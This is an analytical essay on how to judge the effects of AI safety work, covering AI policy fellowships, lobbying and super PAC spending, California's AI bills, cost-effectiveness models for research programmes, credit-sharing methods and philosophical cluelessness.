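### The fellows in Washington

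In October 2023, POLITICO's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find government placements. American law lets nonprofits pay people who work in these offices. Open Philanthropy had recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 group of fellows.

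Three senators leading work on AI legislation had Horizon fellows, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had given a grant to OpenAI and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A former congressman said the use of Horizon appeared to disguise where the money came from.

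Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the programme has no policy goals and doesn't select people for their views on AI risk. Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organisations also fund technology fellows, and Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to charity. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Senator Martin Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, while Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. But POLITICO found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. This weakens Horizon's defence but doesn't disprove it, because Open Philanthropy also wrote that applicants didn't need any particular worldview.

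The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. A source close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some have published arguments against heavy regulation.

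The reporting shows that the fellows had access, but not that they changed any law. Their effect also depends on whose advice they displaced, and was probably largest in offices that would otherwise have relied on company lobbyists. A researcher could compare the bills and questions from offices that received fellows with those from similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one. The comparison would need to start before the fellows arrived, because senators already interested in AI are more likely to ask for one.

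The arrangement clearly reduced trust. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". A week after POLITICO's story, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of the city's new AI think tanks had links to effective altruism. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so "covertly" was unfair to it, but few people who dealt with a senator's adviser would have known who paid the adviser's salary. If fellows named their funders whenever they worked on AI policy, it would do the programme little harm and leave its critics less to expose.

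### Does safety advocacy serve the largest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules that should restrain an industry end up protecting its leading companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told POLITICO that licensing would do this, because only a few companies could afford to comply. Sam Altman had himself asked Congress to introduce licensing. A researcher at RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the draft was unfinished and that funders don't influence its conclusions.

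Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller companies that the rules didn't cover. He and Raji could each be right about different laws. Suppose a safety audit costs $5 million. That is 0.025 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but 25 per cent for a start-up that sells $20 million. A law that applied to both would protect the large company. Exempting the start-up would avoid this, though the start-up might then hesitate to grow past the point where the rules begin.

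AI companies' conduct since 2023 counts against the idea that they want safety laws to protect them from competition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to a political committee that opposes candidates who support such laws. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage employees from talking publicly about extinction, which would be strange if the companies' warnings about it were marketing.

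Anthropic is harder to judge because it has spent heavily to support stricter rules. Its founders' history suggests that it may sincerely want them, but it may also benefit if its competitors find them more expensive to follow. Jack Clark, one of the founders, opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The sensible test of a particular rule is how much harder it makes it for new companies to compete. A single national law could also serve the large companies if they help to write it and it overrides stricter state laws.

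### The money against regulation

Opposition to AI regulation became much better organised in 2025 and 2026. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were among those who had put $50 million into Leading the Future. This is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who wanted a single national approach to AI. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections.

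Safety advocates started a super PAC of their own, Public First, which hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic pledged $20 million of this. By about June 2026 Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million and Public First more than $13 million, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. A third group, Innovation Council Action, said it would spend $100 million to promote President Trump's AI policies, but Transformer found no sign that it had spent anything.

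Leading the Future copied a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Its advertisements discuss popular subjects such as jobs and immigration and may not mention AI. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the committee spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. If Truthout and Transformer counted the same period, roughly a third of the committee's spending went towards opposing Bores.

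Safety groups have also given opponents material to use. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, reported that Humans First, which presented itself to conservatives as a grassroots campaign, was started by staff at the Center for AI Safety. The newsletter says NBC News confirmed who the founders were. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, shared the story and has accused groups linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Conservative support is valuable to the field, but a campaign that hides its origins can lose that support when someone reveals them.

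AI companies would very probably have fought regulation even without the safety movement. They are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and voters are angry about electricity bills and worried about jobs. State legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills by 2024, on many subjects besides catastrophe. The cryptocurrency industry built a similar political operation, although no comparable movement was warning that its product might kill everyone.

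Safety advocacy probably affected when the opposition organised and whom it attacked. The author of a safety law was an obvious opponent for a campaign. Someone could estimate this effect by comparing what the committees spent against supporters of catastrophic-risk laws with what they spent against equally prominent supporters of other AI rules, such as limits on data centres. If the amounts were similar, safety advocacy would have added little to the hostility.

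### Who can take credit for a law?

California shows how hard it is to say who caused a law. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academic experts for advice. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

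| Requirement for developers of the largest models | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Pay for yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |

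Safety groups can fairly claim that they helped to put catastrophic risk on the agenda, and that three of their requirements survived. But Wiener credited the governor's experts with guiding the second bill. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the three who led those experts, had publicly opposed the first. Her support for greater transparency may have carried weight because she had never been part of the safety movement. Companies had also already published safety frameworks, following METR's proposal, which made it easier for them to accept a law requiring one. The law therefore depended on safety groups, experts outside the movement and the companies' earlier voluntary policies, and might not have passed if any of them had been missing.

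Participants' later accounts are weak evidence. In September 2026 Bores complained that OpenAI's lobbyists were claiming to have supported bills they had lobbied against. Drafts, amendments and letters from before a vote are more reliable, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know which side would win. SB 53's history suggests that the ambitious first bill was useful even though it failed, but California might have reached the same transparency rules without it, perhaps a year or two later.

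The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes the outside audits that California dropped. Congress had gone home until after the midterm elections without passing any AI law, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. The administration behind the accord has ridiculed the safety movement, and one White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". Officials can therefore adopt an idea while still disliking the people who promoted it.

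Safety groups had argued for audits for several years, but the break-in at Hugging Face and the employees' warnings gave the government an urgent reason to act. If the accord reduces the pressure on Congress to pass binding rules, the groups that made audits respectable will have helped produce a weaker result than they wanted.

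## How have people tried to calculate these effects?

A funder choosing between a student group and a conference workshop needs a common unit to compare them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and advocacy, commissioned models that use research time as the unit. Others have tried to put a dollar value on a whole career, or to divide the credit for a result among everyone who helped produce it.

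### Quality-adjusted research years

CAIS's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist who has average ability for the machine-learning profession and is at peak productivity. The scientist works on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less, depending on three weights:

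- **type of researcher:** a professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one;
- **ability:** someone ten times as good as average counts as 10;
- **relevance:** research on trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model) counts as 10, research on stopping AI from seeking power as 100, and research with little bearing on safety as 0.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula, which covers the 60 years after a programme starts:

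QARYs per participant = type × ability × total over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

benefit = QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it

cost-effectiveness = benefit ÷ cost in millions of dollars

In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and working on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. Before the time discount and other adjustments, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students add 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

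A real programme needs more guesswork. CAIS's best result was for a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which cost $5,200. The published code gives about 310 attendees, who count as about 680 scientists because some of them were professors. The event supposedly raised the average relevance of their later research from 0.206 to 0.257. After the adjustments for productivity, departures from AI and the time discount, 60 years are worth about 4.3 present-day years. So the event added

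680 × 0.0514 × 4.3 = 150 QARYs, or about 29,000 per $1 million

That is half a year of extra research per attendee, and CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. The relevance figures came from asking people who had run such programmes what they thought attendees would work on. Nobody compared the attendees' papers before and after the event with those of similar researchers who did not attend, though CAIS's modelling team recommends doing so in future.

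| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying one very able PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university (a composite of several) | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying one very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
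| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

CAIS rated some of its own programmes using its own weights, but its summer course came second from last, so the results don't look like simple self-promotion. Atlas's organisers were too busy to check their programme's figures, and the modelling team says it leaned towards optimism to compensate.

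### Why the results differ 6,000-fold

Cost per person explains nearly all of the gap between Atlas and the social. The model's figures imply about 112 Atlas participants at about $80,000 each, while the social cost about $17 per person. The benefit per person is similar, at 0.38 QARYs for Atlas and 0.48 for the social.

That near-equality is the first reason to doubt the estimates. It is hard to believe that an evening's conversation changes a person's research as much as a ten-day residential programme and a scholarship, even if the people at the social are already researchers and the programme's participants are still at school. If the social's true effect were a hundredth of CAIS's estimate, it would add 290 QARYs per $1 million and rank below the undergraduate stipends. A funder also couldn't spend $1 million this way, because it would have to hold about 190 socials and would soon run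 out of new people to invite. The modelling team itself says socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

Relevance also has a large effect on the estimates. The team considered a hypothetical version of the trojans prize with $15,000 less in awards and a new topic, discouraging AI from seeking power. The estimate rose from 26 to 490 QARYs because CAIS considers the new topic ten times as relevant. The team accepts that plausible opinions about relevance could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. Readers who disagree with CAIS about which research is useful would need to put in their own weights before using the ranking.

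### The discount rate

In the model, research loses 20 per cent of its value for each year it is delayed. A third-year undergraduate takes about eight years to finish a PhD, and a year of research done then is worth 0.8⁸ = 0.168 of a year done today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year would value that later year at 1.2⁸ = 4.3 years done today, which is 26 times as much.

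CAIS justifies the 20 per cent rate by arguing that new research fields grow quickly, so early work can influence everyone who joins later. If interpretability research had begun a year earlier, for example, the team thinks the field might now have 20 per cent more researchers. The opposing argument is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models. Paul Christiano's experience with RLHF partly supports this, since most of the research he hoped would build on it didn't work well with the models of the time.

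The discount rate affects student programmes most. Before the adjustments for time, productivity and people leaving AI, Atlas scored 340 QARYs per $1 million. Those adjustments reduced its score about 70-fold but the student group's only 20-fold, because the group includes PhD students who will produce research soon. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

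Discounting future research smoothly over time may also be a mistake. Someone who is confident that dangerous AI will arrive in five years should give full weight to research that helps before then and almost none to research that comes after. By that reasoning, a programme for 16-year-olds is nearly worthless as a source of researchers, however cheap it is.

### What a QARY leaves out

The model covers only technical research. It assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so a fellowship that places advisers in Congress would score close to zero even if it changed a law. If Allan Dafoe was right that most of the value of governance research lies outside the research product, QARYs would exclude most of what such a programme achieves.

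It also leaves out diffuse effects, such as an attendee going home and persuading three colleagues. It doesn't account for interactions between programmes either, so separate estimates could count the same career twice, or make two programmes look useless when they would have worked in combination.

The published formula has no term for harm. A programme can score below zero only by drawing people away from more relevant research. A graduate who goes on to train larger models adds nothing to the score, just like one who leaves research altogether.

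Adding such a term would be easy. Suppose that in the ten-student example the programme also gives each student a 2 per cent chance of an equally long career in capabilities work. Let h be the harm one capabilities researcher does, relative to the good one safety researcher does, as in the break-even rule for talent drain. The benefit becomes 11.6 × (1 − h) QARYs, which is 10.4 if h is 0.1 and negative if h is above 1. CAIS could have shown its results for several values of h, as it did for the discount rate.

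### Putting a price on a career

QARYs measure only research, so they can't show whether a safety career does more good than one in medicine. Hazem (2026) tried to answer that kind of question in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hazem, a first-year university student deciding between AI safety and starting a business, built a calculator that converts the value of a safety career into an equivalent donation to the charities GiveWell recommends, which save a life for about $4,000.

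The main default inputs are:

- a 0.75 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe;
- a 5 per cent cut in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles;
- 1.7 quality-adjusted years of work before AGI arrives, in a field total of about 15,000;
- a 30 per cent chance that nobody equally good would have done the work;
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations.

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. The expected number of lives saved is then

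0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.00016 × 0.3 × 90 billion ≈ 1,700

At $4,000 each, those lives are worth about $6.6 million. Hazem's spreadsheet gives $13.6 million, so it must combine the inputs differently. It may credit each researcher with an average share of everything the field achieves. That share is larger than the effect of adding one more researcher, because each extra year of research is a smaller fraction of a doubling than the last.

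The inputs matter far more than that twofold difference. Hazem had attributed the 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but in May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25 per cent. Using that figure would multiply the total by 33, to about $450 million. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had not checked the number. The article now begins with a correction, and Hazem endorses the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

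Checking could not fix the second input, because nobody has measured how much risk falls when safety research doubles. The 5 per cent figure came from a comment on an internet forum. CAIS's team avoided this problem by ending its calculation at research years. It recognised that estimating the reduction in risk would make programmes easier to compare, but thought that doing so would require assumptions that were too strong.

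Several readers of *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* noticed that its calculator could not account for safety work that does harm. One thought this was the biggest omission, because much past safety research had probably made AI easier to sell. Hazem suggested a 90 per cent chance that doubling the research cuts the risk by a tenth, and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by a tenth. The expected cut is then 8 per cent instead of 10, which lowers the value of a career by only a fifth, but if benefit and harm were equally likely, the value would be zero.

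The research organisation Rethink Priorities has a calculator that does allow for harm. It compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk by running the same calculation many times with different inputs. According to one of Hazem's readers, its default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4 per cent chance of having no effect, and a 70 per cent chance that any effect it does have is good. On those odds, the project is harmful on average if a bad effect would be more than about 2.3 times (70 ÷ 30) as large as a good one.

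Knowing which work is harmful would be better than applying the same odds to everyone. In the discussion of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, one person expects some people's work to do more harm than good, but notes that everyone disagrees about whose. Hazem's critic thinks nobody should start a safety career without a theory of why past safety work was harmful and how to avoid repeating it. He considers building that theory more important than adjusting a calculator.

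Some calculations count only harm. According to one online estimate, a 400-hour machine-learning project with no safety purpose would shorten existing people's lives by a combined 17 years, or about 370 hours for every hour worked, by bringing dangerous AI slightly closer. Like Hazem's result, this estimate multiplies a tiny change in risk by a huge number of people, so the result can be an enormous benefit or an enormous harm, depending on whether the estimator assumes that the risk falls or rises.

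### Dividing the credit

Both kinds of model compare the world with and without one programme, which gives strange answers when several organisations contribute to the same result. Suppose a researcher enters the field only if funder F pays for the training and either programme A or programme B provides it, and all three are available. Without F there would be no new researcher, so F's counterfactual impact is one whole career. If either programme were missing, the other would have trained the same person, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though F would have achieved nothing if neither had existed.

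The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor gets the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Who completes the result |
|---|---|
| F, A, B | A |
| F, B, A | B |
| A, F, B | F |
| B, F, A | F |
| A, B, F | F |
| B, A, F | F |

F completes the result in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so F gets 4/6 of the credit and A and B get 1/6 each. The shares are the same for a job with two equally good applicants, where the employer takes the place of F.

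Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. His first reason is that individual counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total impact. In his example, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each can truthfully claim all 15 units. Because 15 is more than 10, both choose the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley rule, each would get credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both would choose the separate ones.

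Claims of counterfactual impact can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a counterfactual difference, but the Shapley rule gives each of them half the credit.

Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people each release a dangerous AI model that any one of them could have released alone. On a simple counterfactual calculation, none of them is responsible for the damage, because it would have happened anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the responsibility. This fits the moral objection to taking a capabilities job on the grounds that someone else would do it, though it doesn't change how much damage one person could prevent by refusing.

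A funder can't work out from shares of credit what its next grant will change. A grant to A adds nothing if B already has its funding and will train the researcher, even though A's share is a sixth, but the same grant adds one researcher if B is about to close. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem in reply to Sempere. If one donor has already paid half the cost of the joint project, the other can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by giving elsewhere, and should obviously complete it. Ord suggested using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open and treating choices that others have already made as fixed.

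A reader of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gave an example where the choices are open and the rule still misleads. Three teams could each try to develop a vaccine, with a 50 per cent chance of success. A vaccine is worth 8 units, and each attempt costs 2 units.

| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
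| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

The third team adds one unit of expected benefit and costs two, so it should do something else. But with three teams involved, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which is positive, so teams that relied on this value would all go ahead. A defender of the rule replied that each team should compare its share with what it could achieve elsewhere, but that helps only if the team has a better option.

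*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* argues that large funders are rarely in Ord's situation, because other donors watch them and adjust their plans. This applies to AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provides more than half the money. If it always waited for others to give first so that its own grant would be decisive, other funders would learn to wait too.

The same essay calls the Shapley value indisputably correct for cooperation. A separate introduction to the method, also called *Shapley values*, says more reasonably that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct, and that the Shapley value is just a rule with some sensible properties. For example, the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and someone who adds nothing gets nothing.

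Each contributor's share of the credit depends on who counts as a separate contributor. Sempere describes a charity whose reminders help an Indian state vaccinate another 500,000 people. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, although its work is the same. An AI safety group could likewise change its share of the credit for a law by listing more or fewer allies.

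Shapley values also require more counterfactual estimates than the method they replace. Three contributors have eight possible combinations, including the one with no contributors, and ten have 1,024. An evaluator who can't tell what would have happened without one fellowship won't be able to tell what would have happened under every combination of fellowships, funders and mentors. Shapley values are therefore more useful for stopping several organisations from each claiming full credit for the same person's career than for choosing between grants.

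### Tracing one decision

Evaluators can use process tracing, a method from political science, to investigate some effects that are harder to model. They start with a single decision and work backwards through documents and interviews. They write down rival explanations for the decision and list the evidence each should have left.

Suppose a safety group says that its report persuaded a minister to require audits. If the minister's office received the report only after the decision, the claim is false. Receiving it earlier proves little, because ministers receive many reports. A draft law that repeats the report's unusual wording is much stronger evidence, because that wording would be unlikely to appear if the claim were false.

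Evaluators can put numbers on this. Say the claim starts with even odds, and a draft like that would turn up 40 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 2 per cent of the time if it is false. Finding one raises the probability of the claim to

0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.02) = 95 per cent

Searching and finding nothing lowers it only to 38 per cent, because most true claims would leave no such draft either.

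In an evaluation published in 2017, Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce tested specific claims about how a campaign for universal health care in Ghana had contributed to health policy. For each claim, they asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

The same method would suit Anthropic's 2023 safety policy. Anthropic publicly thanked METR, which is strong evidence that METR influenced the policy but weak evidence that Anthropic would have had no policy without METR. Anthropic might have thanked METR just as warmly if it had already been planning one.

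Process tracing can cover laws, company decisions and harm, all of which QARYs leave out. An evaluator could use it to ask whether a safety team's forecasts persuaded a company to build a larger model. But it takes weeks per case, depends on records that companies may not release, and can't show how often such influence happens. If an organisation chooses only its successes for study, even a perfect investigation will give a misleading picture of its work as a whole. A fairer sample would include decisions it tried and failed to influence.

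### Paying for results afterwards

In retrospective funding, a funder promises to pay for useful work once people can see what it achieved, so the funder judges results instead of forecasting them. Investors can cover the costs in the meantime, in return for a share of any payment. Christiano and the AI researcher Katja Grace tried a small version in 2015, buying certificates for altruistic projects that people had already carried out. The blockchain project Optimism used the idea on a larger scale in late 2021, when it divided $1 million among 58 projects that had already benefited users of the Ethereum network.

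The method can reward unplanned benefits. If a reading group unexpectedly led a member to found a good research organisation, the group could receive money for that, although nobody would have promised it in a grant application. Judging past work is also usually easier than predicting its effects, since the judges at least know what happened.

People who judge safety work after the fact still don't know what would have happened without it. In early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka could not agree on whether early work on RLHF had done more good than harm. A panel deciding how much to pay for that work would have faced the same dispute, and would also have had to divide the payment among everyone who contributed. If safety work prevents a catastrophe, the judges may have no visible result to assess.

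Harm creates a worse problem, because a funder can refuse to pay for a bad result but can't normally charge investors for it. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $3 million of harm. On average it does $1 million of harm. But an investor who expects full payment for success and nothing for failure expects to receive $500,000, a profit of $400,000. Retrospective funding would therefore attract money to risky projects that a careful grantmaker would refuse. Judges could ask what a sensible person would have expected when the project began, and refuse to pay for a bad bet that happened to succeed, but they would then need the forecast that the method was supposed to replace.

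## Why do the estimates stay uncertain, and how can an organisation act without them?

Better records would reduce some of the uncertainty about second-order effects. Fellowships could follow up with the applicants they reject, employers could note who came second for each job, and AI companies could release early drafts of their safety policies. Most of this would be cheap. Even complete records would leave four difficulties: history has happened only once, nobody has seen the final outcome, programmes affect one another, and a few rare events may matter more than everything else combined.

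### What better records can't settle

Nobody can compare the history of AI with one in which OpenAI never existed. Documents can narrow the possibilities, for instance by showing how close Google was to building a giant language model of its own. But two people could read every document and still disagree about whether such models would have arrived six months or three years later without OpenAI.

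Most safety work aims to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so evaluators count jobs, papers and laws rather than catastrophes prevented. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, doubts that anyone will ever have good evidence that raising awareness of AI risk achieves its ultimate aim, because the effects take too long to unfold. People rely on conjecture, which has a poor record in fields where someone can check it.

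Even seeing how things turn out would teach people surprisingly little. Suppose someone is undecided between two theories, one that safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent, and another that it left the risk at 20. If no catastrophe happens, their confidence that the work helped should rise only from 50 to 52 per cent:

0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.80) = 0.52

Comparisons with rejected applicants can also mislead, because programmes compete for the same people and their graduates compete for the same jobs. A funder could reduce this problem by randomising places instead of people, for example by starting AI safety groups at a random half of 60 universities and comparing their students with those at the other half. This would capture the groups' influence on members' friends and classmates. But students from all 60 universities would later apply for many of the same jobs, so graduates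 from one half could still displace graduates from the other. To remove the problem completely, the funder would need to compare two AI safety fields that had no contact with each other.

### A small chance of a large harm

Suppose a training programme reliably produces 10 units of benefit, but has a small chance, p, of helping to cause 2,000 units of harm. A graduate might start a company that makes the AI race much worse, for example. The programme's average value is

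10 − (p × 2,000)

which is zero when p is 0.5 per cent.

| Chance of the large harm (p) | Average value of the programme | Chance that 100 such programmes cause no large harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +6 | 82% |
| 0.4% | +2 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 61% |
| 0.6% | −2 | 55% |
| 1% | −10 | 37% |

A funder who ran 100 of these programmes would probably see no disaster whether p was 0.4 or 0.6 per cent, although the programme is worth running in one case and not in the other. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need about 19,500 programmes in each of two groups. This assumes the usual standards, which are a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

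(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.006 × 0.994) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 19,500

Laura Thomas-Walters's audit covered 17 talent programmes, but it would take 598 in a row without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one is below 0.5 per cent per programme.

Breaking p into steps helps a little. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a graduate founds a company to build more powerful AI, a 20 per cent chance that the graduate would not have done so without the programme, and a 40 per cent chance that the company does the 2,000 units of harm. Multiplying these gives a p of 0.4 per cent. Career records could improve the 5 per cent estimate, and a study of rejected applicants might improve the 20 per cent estimate. The 40 per cent estimate depends on the kind of judgement people still dispute about OpenAI and Anthropic. Raising it to 60 per cent makes p 0.6 per cent and the programme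 harmful on average.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

A funder could guess p and act on the guess, though philosophers disagree about whether such a guess can justify a decision. They call this difficulty cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are good or bad.

James Lenman gave the best-known version of the argument in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which attacks consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his reasoning. Many acts affect, directly or indirectly, which people are born. Those people go on to affect others, so an act's foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean". Mogensen gives the example of Johann Kühberger who, according to his colleague, the priest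 Max Tremmel, said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves thinks most cases of this kind are harmless. Her example is helping an old lady across the road, which delays both people, and everyone they then meet, by a few seconds. If one of them conceives a child that day, it will probably be a different child, with different descendants. These effects are enormous and don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will typically be about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) in either direction.

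But the helper has no reason to expect the total to be bad rather than good. Helping could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, for example, and not helping could just as plausibly lead to one. The expected value of helping therefore depends only on the effects the helper can foresee. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

Greaves's argument gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejects this principle, which can lead to contradictions if people apply it without limits. For example, the chance that a book taken from an unknown shelf is red could be one half (red or not red) or one seventh (if there are seven colours). Greaves accepts that the general principle fails, but argues that some restricted version must be right. Without one, nobody could put the chance of heads at one half for an unfamiliar coin, or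 draw conclusions from a medical trial.

Complex cluelessness is harder to escape. It arises when someone has specific reasons to think an act's wider effects will be good, other specific reasons to think they will be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving away mosquito nets. Strong evidence shows that the nets save children's lives. But saving lives also changes the population's size, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be better. Free health care from foreign charities may also make citizens less likely to demand it from their own governments. The arguments for and against aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to treat them as equally strong.

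A fellowship for AI safety researchers has effects of both kinds. Two fellows may marry and have a child who would not otherwise have existed, but this gives a funder no reason to run or cancel the fellowship. The second-order effects that people argue about do provide reasons, and they point in both directions. We might expect good effects because safety work is neglected and MATS alumni have founded useful organisations, but people who worried about AI risk also helped to create the companies that now race, which is a reason to expect bad effects. These are different kinds of evidence, and there is no agreement on how many researchers it takes to make up for a lost month.

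Some philosophers think even simple cases are a problem. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

### Using a range of probabilities

Mogensen follows Greaves in suggesting that someone in a complex case should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. He combines this with the maximality rule, under which one option is preferable to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range.

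Suppose the evidence on the training programme allows any value of p from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. The programme's average value then ranges from +8 to −4, so the funder has no reason to prefer running it or cancelling it, and may do either. If the benefit were 13 units instead of 10, the range would be +11 to −1, and the funder could still do either.

Mogensen compares a charity that saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by paying for mosquito nets with one that spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. He argues that under the maximality rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer the nets, because the nets could slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction, and even a minute change in that chance could outweigh everything else. He expects work on AI risk to face the same difficulty.

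He presents this as a challenge and doesn't claim to have discovered which charities are best. He says he can't rule out the maximality rule, but he doesn't claim it is correct. He also admits he can't prove that a sensible person's range would have to be so wide, and says he is inclined to believe the usual recommendations anyway.

The rule also has a strange result, which Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Each bet might lose money on average, so the rule allows a person to refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A funder could make the same mistake by separately rejecting one project that would help if advanced AI arrives soon and another that would help if it arrives late.

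In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, DiGiovanni (2026) reaches the more sweeping conclusion that concern for everyone's welfare can't tell people what to do, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, still can. He argues that to prefer one act to another for everyone's sake, people need grounds to think that a much better-informed version of themselves would prefer it too. He thinks their picture of the consequences is nearly always too coarse to give them such grounds, because many possible consequences haven't occurred to anyone.

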